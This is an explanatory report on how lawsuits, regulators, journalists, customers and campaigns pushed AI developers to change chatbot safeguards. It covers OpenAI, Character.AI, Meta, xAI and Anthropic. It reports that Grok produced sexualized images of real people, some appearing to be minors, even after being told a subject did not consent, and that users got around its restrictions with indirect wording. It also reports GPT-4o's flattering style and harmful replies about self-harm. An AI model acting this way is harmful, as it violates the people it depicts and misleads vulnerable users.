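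In September OpenAI began sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. The company said these models followed safety rules more consistently. On 27 October it reported that 91% of an updated model's replies met company standards in a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It also reported that the model stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

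OpenAI ran these tests itself and graded them against its own standard. It chose hard cases, so the 9% failure rate doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails users in general. But the company also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. If 1% of them got a bad reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

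The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had published a less favorable test two weeks earlier. It gave 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to two OpenAI models, and judged 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that the group had used the version sold to software developers, which lacked ChatGPT's extra protections, and that the test didn't cover its October improvements. The objection is fair if the figures are treated as a test of ChatGPT, but they do suggest that the newer model was not automatically safer.

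OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. Linking a parent's account to a teenager's reduces graphic content and sexual or violent role-play. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off voice mode, image generation or its memory of past chats. If the system detects a possible risk of self-harm, a small team reviews the case and may alert the parent.

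Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, got around the controls in about five minutes by logging out and making a new account. When he tested the alerts, one took roughly 24 hours to arrive. He tested in only one household, and OpenAI may have shortened the delay since. The workaround is a more basic weakness than the delay, because the controls work only if a teenager agrees to link an account and keeps using it.

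OpenAI launched age prediction on 20 January 2026 to cover teenagers whose parents had not set up parental controls. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day it is active and how the person uses ChatGPT. Users it classifies as minors, and some whose age is unclear, get the restricted version. Adults can lift the restrictions by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the system had at one stage misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

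### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

| Date | Measure | Time since the latest major filing | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI: warnings and changes for minors | Same day (Garcia) | Safety work that the company said it had done over the previous six months |
| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI: separate teen model | 3 days (two families in Texas) | Garcia's suit; the company said it had developed the model over the past month |
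| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI: ban on open-ended chat announced | About six weeks (three more families) | Federal Trade Commission inquiry, new California law on companion chatbots, a Senate bill introduced the day before |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI: parental controls promised within a month | 7 days (Raine) | Pressure from attorneys general |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI: age prediction announced | 21 days (Raine) | Senate hearing the same day |
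| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI: results for the updated model | 62 days (Raine) | Work on users in distress announced on 4 August |

Character.AI must have been working on its first safeguards before Garcia filed, because engineers can't design and test them in an afternoon. Her suit more plausibly determined when the company announced them. Sewell had died eight months earlier, and the company may have begun the work because of his death or because it expected a lawsuit. The teen model came three days after the Texas suit but was already in development, so that suit can't have prompted it. Garcia's suit could have, since the company dated the work to the weeks after she filed.

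Character.AI attributed the 2025 ban to news reports and questions from regulators. It did not credit the families, but as a defendant it had an obvious reason not to. The company also lost users because of the ban, though it said less than 10% of its users were minors, and the ban would have been an odd response to a single complaint. The lawsuits supplied much of what the reporters and regulators were asking about, so they probably contributed even if officials influenced the company more directly. The settlement came after the ban took effect, so it can't have caused it.

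The evidence that the Raines influenced OpenAI is strongest for parental controls. The Raines asked a court in their complaint to order parental controls, age verification and alerts to parents, and OpenAI announced a version of all three within three weeks. It did not announce the independent monitor they wanted, or agree to end every conversation about suicide methods automatically. The attorneys general of California and Delaware may also have influenced OpenAI, which was asking them to approve its restructuring. On 5 September, both wrote to the company about the safety of young users. OpenAI had promised parental controls three days before that letter, which suggests the lawsuit was the earlier cause, although the two offices had already been talking to the company.

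OpenAI was already working on how ChatGPT handles distress before the Raines sued. On 4 August, three weeks before the suit, it said it was improving how ChatGPT recognized distress and adding reminders to take breaks during long sessions. The suit may have sped up that work or prompted the admission about long conversations.

Adding protections also carried some legal risk for OpenAI. Federal courts ordinarily bar plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that a product was defective, but California's courts have allowed it in strict liability cases since 1974. The Raines' lawyers could therefore ask a jury why OpenAI had not offered parental controls while Adam was alive. OpenAI added them anyway, which suggests it thought doing nothing would be worse.

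### The state investigations

The investigation by 42 state attorneys general came too late to have caused any of these changes. New York subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for documents on subjects including its treatment of minors, its efforts to keep users engaged, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users (Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". As of early December, the coalition has announced no findings or settlement.

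Some states have filed their own lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in early June, alleging negligence and deceptive trade practices (Today.Az's *OpenAI investigated by 42 US State attorneys general* (2026)). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate but coordinated suits, with long identical passages and the same outside lawyers. No public evidence shows that these suits resulted from the 42-state investigation.

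*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't. This may be easier to prove than a family's case. The Raines have to persuade a jury that ChatGPT caused their son's death, which OpenAI can dispute by pointing to other factors in his life. A state can try to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading without tying them to any particular death.

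The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and doing too little to find out which users are children. A mother filed a proposed class action over similar conduct on 13 October. Age prediction matters to both claims because a company that can estimate a user's age for safety purposes will find it harder to say it didn't know it was collecting children's data. The states also point out that children can easily get around some of ChatGPT's guardrails, and they describe the company's safety measures as part of a façade. If a court agrees, OpenAI may have to show that its protections actually work.

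## Investigative reporting and regulators at Meta and xAI

In August 2025 the news agency Reuters published Meta's written rules on what its chatbots could tell children. This was broader evidence than the families suing Character.AI and OpenAI had, since each family's records showed what a chatbot told one child. In January 2026, users of the social network X could see Grok, xAI's chatbot, editing photographs of strangers to remove their clothes. Officials responded to both stories within days, and both companies changed their products.

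### What Meta's rules allowed

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the company's assistant, Meta AI, and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the Reuters story, carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They allowed it to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece", but barred it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other rules let Meta AI argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or invent a disease for a living member of the British royal family if it added that the story was untrue.

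Meta confirmed that the document was real, but its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The standards also reflected detailed thought about sexual content. If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, for example, they suggested generating a picture of her holding an enormous fish. In Meta's defense, the standards described the limits of what was tolerable rather than ideal replies, and the people who approved the 200-page document may not have read every example.

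The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. A company can dismiss a bad reply as a malfunction or blame the user for provoking it, but Meta couldn't use either excuse for a rule its own lawyers had approved.

Meta removed the passages on flirting and romance with children from its chatbot rules after Reuters asked about them and before the story appeared. The company confirmed this, and no official had yet reacted to the document, so the reporting almost certainly caused the removal. But Meta spokesman Andy Stone acknowledged that the company hadn't revised other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta also declined to share the updated document, so outsiders couldn't check the new rules and could only test the chatbots' replies.

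### What officials did about Meta

The day after the story, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an inquiry. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he demanded every draft and final version of the standards by 19 September, along with a list of the products they governed and the company's known gaps in enforcement. The drafts could show who had proposed the passages and whether anyone had objected. But the letter wasn't a subpoena, and Meta faced no automatic penalty for an incomplete answer. Hawley chaired the September hearing at which Megan Garcia testified, and in October he introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

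On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They cited the rulebook and warned that companies that knowingly harmed children would answer for it. Four days later Meta said it was retraining its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers (The Decoder, *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*, 2025). In the meantime, teenagers would have access to only a limited group of AI characters.

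The part about romance is a direct response to the Reuters story. The part about suicide was probably prompted more by the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed three days earlier. The attorneys general may have led Meta to act sooner, but the company had known since early August that the rulebook was about to become public, and may have been planning the changes since then.

On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from keeping users engaged. (Instagram belongs to Meta but received its own order.) The companies had to answer, but the commission was using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Meta's retraining came before the orders, so they can't explain it. After receiving its order,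 xAI still launched the image tool that caused its own scandal three months later.

California's SB 243 gave some of these demands legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must publish how they handle talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it might be time for a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

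State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced SB 243 that January, before the Reuters story, so the story can't have inspired the bill, though it may have helped it pass. The law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing a minor sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. It doesn't ban everything that Meta's rulebook allowed. A chatbot could probably call an eight-year-old's body a masterpiece without violating either requirement. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using many companion chatbots.

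Meta announced parental controls on 17 October. Parents would be able to turn off private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see what topics their children discussed, but not turn off the Meta AI assistant. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready. SB 243 had just taken effect, and Meta was about to face trials over the effects of its social networks on children. OpenAI and Character.AI had also restricted minors' use of their chatbots the previous autumn, so pressure on the whole industry explains Meta's later steps better than the rulebook does.

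### The flood of Grok images

In December 2025, xAI, which had released earlier Grok models without safety reports, made image generation and editing available to all Grok users. On X, people could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly.

The nonprofit AI Forensics analyzed 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger (Fortune, 2026; Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, and that 23,000 of them showed children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger,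 Freedman and Thompson, 2026) put the number of sexualized images of women at 1.8 million or more.

These are estimates, and the legal status of the images of children is less certain than some accounts suggest. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. But *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (The Herald, 2026) reports that Australia's online safety regulator said the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet that definition under Australian law. Still, Grok was clearly digitally undressing real people on a huge scale.

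### Which official act came before which restriction

By 3 January, Grok's account on X had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", as quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its developer is doing, and on 6 January users could still get Grok to generate an image of a woman in a transparent bikini. The restrictions came after officials had set deadlines.

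| Dates in 2026 | Official acts | How X and xAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 January | India gives X 72 hours to report on its response; Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, gives it until 9 January | On 9 January, they limit Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| 10 to 14 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom and California open investigations | On 14 January, they stop Grok's X account from editing real people into revealing clothes, and block the generation of such images on X where they are illegal |
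| January | The Philippines blocks Grok | They pledge to remove the image-manipulation tools that had raised child-safety concerns |
| 16 January to 3 February | California orders X and xAI to stop generating such images without consent; the European Commission opens an investigation; French investigators raid X's Paris office | They don't answer Reuters' questions about whether they have changed anything further |
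| By 14 October | Ofcom tells X that unverified accounts could reach some age-restricted pornography | X fixes this immediately |

The limit to paying subscribers came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, which Ofcom (2026) had described as firm. Indonesia didn't block Grok until the next day, although *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) presents the limit as a response to the national blocks. The limit did little to protect the people in the photographs. Subscribers could still use Grok to undress them on X, and Grok's website still offered this for free, as Futurism recorded at the time.

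The restrictions of 14 January addressed the complaint much more directly. So many officials had acted in the previous five days that it's impossible to credit any single one. California probably had the least influence, since it announced its investigation only hours before X announced the restrictions. But the wording suggests that X was worried about the law. It said it would block new images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". If X had been responding mainly to disgusted users, it would have had little reason to limit the block to those places. X didn't name the jurisdictions, so people couldn't easily find out whether the block protected them.

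### Tests of the restrictions

The restrictions reduced the number of sexualised images appearing publicly, but nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain found that Grok would still make them in response to private requests. The reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced the images in response to 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In one exchange, a reporter wrote that the man in the photo had been abused as a child and definitely didn't consent, and Grok produced an image of him in a small bikini, covered in oil.

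In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced images for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%, down from 82% in the first round. With so few prompts, the drop could be chance. The reporters also tried identical or nearly identical prompts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama and got no images from any of them, so Grok's behavior was avoidable. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity, so their tests don't show whether Grok would have produced it.

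Other tests had similar results. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported on a think tank's mid-January sample of content that users had made with Grok, most of which showed nudity or sexual activity. In June WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI took down the examples WIRED had found. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) explains that users had learned to describe what they wanted indirectly. It also describes preliminary findings by Canada's privacy commissioner, who had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

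### Slow regulators and quick ones

Meta dealt mainly with U.S. officials, who asked for documents and explanations. None of them could take its chatbots off the market in a week. U.S. officials were similarly cautious with xAI, and Grok kept running there with limited government intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to ask xAI how it would prevent the sexualized images, while Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok.

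The blocks came quickly but didn't last long. Malaysia restored access the same month, after X had added its restrictions, and the Philippines accepted a pledge. The Reuters reporters were in other countries, so their results don't show what Malaysian users could still do. Malaysia's regulator didn't respond when Reuters asked about the findings. Blocks also cut off people who were using the chatbot harmlessly, which is one reason other countries are reluctant to use them.

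Britain could impose larger penalties but took much longer. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue and can ask a court to block a site, but it must first gather evidence and let the company respond. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explained that even a temporary block requires about as much evidence as a full one, and that Ofcom can't start the court process unless the breach is continuing (Griffiths, 2026). A company can therefore avoid a block by fixing the problem, which protects the public only if the fix lasts.

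On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because British law mostly covers material that users share with one another or find through a search. X's restrictions of 14 January applied only to Grok on X. In their lawsuits that November, Virginia and Oregon alleged that people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website.

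The public images made it easy to prove what Grok did, but not whether xAI had intended it. In Meta's case, the rulebook provided evidence of intent from the start. Virginia is now trying to show xAI's intent from its published instructions to Grok, which told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" didn't necessarily mean that someone was underage. According to Vergnolle, the Washington Post reported that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. That could mean xAI neglected the risk rather than deliberately taking it, though the difference may not matter much to a state suing over misleading claims about safeguards.

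### The Grok investigations in late 2026

Eleven months after the first complaints, the two main European investigations remained open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page last updated on 14 October, shows that the regulator had narrowed its inquiry to illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding against X. Ofcom had also tested Grok on X from its own accounts for part of February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

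The European Commission's investigation concerns the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. If the commission lets X leave Grok out, other platforms could exclude their riskiest features too.

Virginia and Oregon went on to sue Elon Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws on 23 November. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported on 1 December that New Mexico had also sued, alleging that the companies ignored warnings from staff. Virginia's attorney general argues that X's January statements about its new restrictions were "false, deceptive or misleading". The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly to tighten its protections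 and that the people who misused Grok should face prosecution.

Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation. The total would be $250 million if a court counted 100,000 violations, but trivial if it counted only the company's public statements. In May, SpaceX had told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them over Grok.

Lawmakers have been making more of the images illegal. Since 6 February, it has been a crime in Britain to create or request intimate images of people without their consent, and a European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December. If X keeps to the policy it announced in January, it should extend its block to each new place that passes such a law.

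## Pressure from users, rights holders and government customers

Ofcom and the European Commission spent most of 2026 investigating Grok without finishing. Customers and business partners can act sooner, because they don't have to prove that a company broke the law before they cancel a subscription, end a contract or threaten to sue. OpenAI changed course within about three days in each of three disputes, over an old chatbot model, a video app and a military contract. Customers can also press for less caution, as the US Defense Department did when it used its contracts to push Anthropic to remove safeguards.

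### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the previous default model, from ChatGPT. Many users missed GPT-4o's warm manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Complaints filled an online question session with Altman, and some subscribers cancelled, as Ticong reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025).

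By Sunday Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, though only for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the reversal came within 24 hours. Altman soon added that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model again, according to VentureBeat. Giving in cost OpenAI little, because it still had the model and only needed to offer it again to customers paying at least $20 a month.

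People worried about chatbots that flatter their users had reason to regret this. GPT-4o was known for its people-pleasing style (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), and in April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made it too flattering. GPT-4o was also ChatGPT's default model when Adam Raine died that month. Users' attachment to the model didn't show that it was good for them, and those who depended on it most had the strongest reason to protest. However, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of both models suggested that GPT-5 wasn't safer by every measure.

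On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days was arguably not "plenty of notice". The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

The campaign had less leverage over OpenAI this time. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts free users, who couldn't choose the model, it understates the model's following among paying customers. But even if only 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be just 2% of paying ones. OpenAI had also dealt with much of the original complaint. It credited GPT-4o's users with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier tone, so those who mainly wanted warmth could switch. A growing number of lawsuits over ChatGPT's effect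 on vulnerable users also gave OpenAI a reason to drop the model, though it didn't mention them.

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Some refusals are pointless and can be removed safely, but a company that learns about refusals mainly from annoyed customers will hear little about the ones that prevented harm.

### Copyrighted characters and dead celebrities in Sora

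OpenAI launched its Sora video app on 30 September 2025 with an opt-out rule for copyrighted characters. Users could put a character in their videos unless its owner had told OpenAI to block it. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) reports that users were soon making videos of a Nazi SpongeBob and a criminal Pikachu. On 3 October, Altman promised owners more control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", and a share of the revenue in *Sora update #1*.

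An opt-in rule requires OpenAI to get an illustrator's permission before people can use her characters in Sora. Under an opt-out rule, people can use them unless she objects, even if she has never heard of Sora. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that rights holders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025)).

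The studios could threaten OpenAI with expensive lawsuits. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said the company was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits" (CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025)). Altman didn't mention this risk. He credited feedback from users and rights holders, and said many owners were excited about "interactive fan fiction". That may be true, since OpenAI also hoped to do business with the studios. But he wrote that OpenAI had discussed the issue at length before launch. The company had therefore chosen the opt-out rule deliberately and gave it up after three days of objections, which is good evidence that the objections caused the change.

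OpenAI's policy had always required living people's consent, but Sora generated the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without it. Cranston alerted his union. In a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies on 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its guardrails (SAG-AFTRA (2025)). OpenAI also backed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas.

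Dead people had less protection. Users made videos in which Martin Luther King Jr. changed his "I Have a Dream" speech, and Robin Williams's daughter Zelda begged fans to stop sending her videos of her father. After King's estate complained of "disrespectful depictions" and negotiated with OpenAI, the company agreed to take down the King videos. But many historical figures have no estate that would notice such videos or complain.

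OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), so it is hard to say whether the changes to it lasted. Altman had said that OpenAI would work out its approach in Sora and then apply it across its products, so a better test would be whether it has done that.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations. That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic drop the remaining limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department won these concessions before most people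 knew of the dispute.

Anthropic kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for them. He objected to mass surveillance in principle. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly on practical grounds. He thought they might one day be vital to national defense, but that today's AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human.

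Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not the managers of an AI company. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and could choose another supplier, and he offered to help it switch. But on 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

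### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defense. Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began removing Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

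Anthropic told the court that, if the measures stood, it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in total 2026 revenue. It had an incentive to give high estimates because it was asking the court for relief. The court suspended the measures on 26 March, so the actual losses were probably much smaller.

The government also needed Anthropic. On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk. The same day, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly began using it.

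Two courts have since disagreed about why the government punished Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation made under a broader law. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. It also held that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

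The second ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department would not have to buy Claude even if Anthropic won completely.

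### OpenAI's contract and the wording it added

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on 27 February, hours after the government cut off Anthropic. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. But its contract allowed the department to use its models for "all lawful purposes", much the same phrase Anthropic had refused.

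Critics noticed that the contract restricted monitoring only of Americans' "private information", which could leave the department free to analyze location or browsing data bought from brokers, the practice Amodei had warned about. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, insisted that the agreement ruled this out (Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*). Many people weren't convinced. Altman tried to answer thousands of questions on X, and almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a protest, according to Townhall.

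Altman then asked Michael to rework the contract, and on 2 March OpenAI published two clauses that supplement the original ones. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains both the original and the new clauses.

| Subject | Published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", as consistent with existing law | The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws |
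| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | "The Department understands" the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Intelligence work must follow existing law and have a defined foreign intelligence purpose | No published clause, but OpenAI says the department affirmed that these agencies won't use its services without a new agreement |
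| Autonomous weapons | The system won't independently direct them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | No change |

The backlash almost certainly caused the change. The new wording addressed the critics' main complaint within three days. Altman conceded to employees that announcing the deal so quickly had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), and Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered" (TechRadar). It is less clear whether OpenAI was more worried about losing customers or employees.

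### Whether the new wording binds the Pentagon

Lawyers disagreed about how much the additions achieved. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought they were a significant improvement on the issue of surveillance. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement expert at George Washington University's law school, also thought they were an improvement, but said the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally". Intelligence agencies have long collected Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, and have treated this collection as incidental.

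Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, was suspicious of the phrase "the Department understands". A clause that records how the Pentagon understands a limit may be weaker than one that prohibits something. He also thought "tracking" and "monitoring" might imply watching someone over time. If so, the Pentagon could still ask a single question about who had visited a particular mosque and then booked a flight.

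A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the department thinks it gave up nothing, it may read the clauses as banning only what was already illegal, in which case they would do little about the legal surveillance that worried Amodei. Nobody had formally signed the new language when Axios reported it. OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract, so outsiders can't check whether other clauses weaken the added ones.

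The limit on autonomous weapons has a simpler weakness in that it depends partly on the department's own policy. OpenAI says later changes wouldn't loosen the limit, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". But the excerpt gives a date for only one of those policies, a 2023 directive on testing such weapons.

OpenAI may get more protection from its technical controls than from these clauses. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, and has employees with security clearances involved in the work. It could therefore block a prohibited request without going to court. Tillipman asked which part of the contract would prevail if the software blocked a lawful use, and the published excerpts don't settle this.

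The September appeals ruling makes blocking such a use riskier. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk if it might manipulate its product to keep it from performing functions the department considers authorized. If OpenAI's software wouldn't analyze purchased location data and the department believed the contract allowed this analysis, the department could threaten OpenAI with the label it gave Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

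## Campaigns that developers refused or ignored

Many campaigners have lacked the leverage of the Pentagon, which could cancel a contract with Anthropic, or of users, who could cancel ChatGPT. When AIWI asked developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, most kept them private. Even Musk, who could afford a trial, failed to reverse OpenAI's shift to a commercial business. From 2023 to 2025, other campaigners went further and asked developers to stop building more powerful AI, but the companies kept building it.

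### The request for a six-month pause

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,800 people had signed by the end of the month (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*), and the total later passed 30,000. The signatories included Elon Musk, the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three DeepMind researchers (The Decoder).

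Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other research could continue and existing products could stay on sale. If the labs refused to pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, didn't explain how. This was a serious gap because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training methods secret, so nobody else knew exactly which systems the pause would cover.

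Nobody behind the letter could penalize developers for refusing, and its supporters were easy to criticize. Four experts whose research the letter cited told Reuters they were concerned about it. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, and he had registered xAI that same month.

Altman replied in April that the letter lacked technical nuance, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. If so, OpenAI did roughly what the signatories wanted for part of the six months, but it gave no sign that the letter was the reason. By November Altman was saying the company was working on GPT-5. Google didn't pause. On 10 May it announced that it was training Gemini, and in December it said the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks it reported. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, but that model was probably weaker than GPT-4, so training it wouldn't have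 broken the proposed pause. No government imposed a moratorium.

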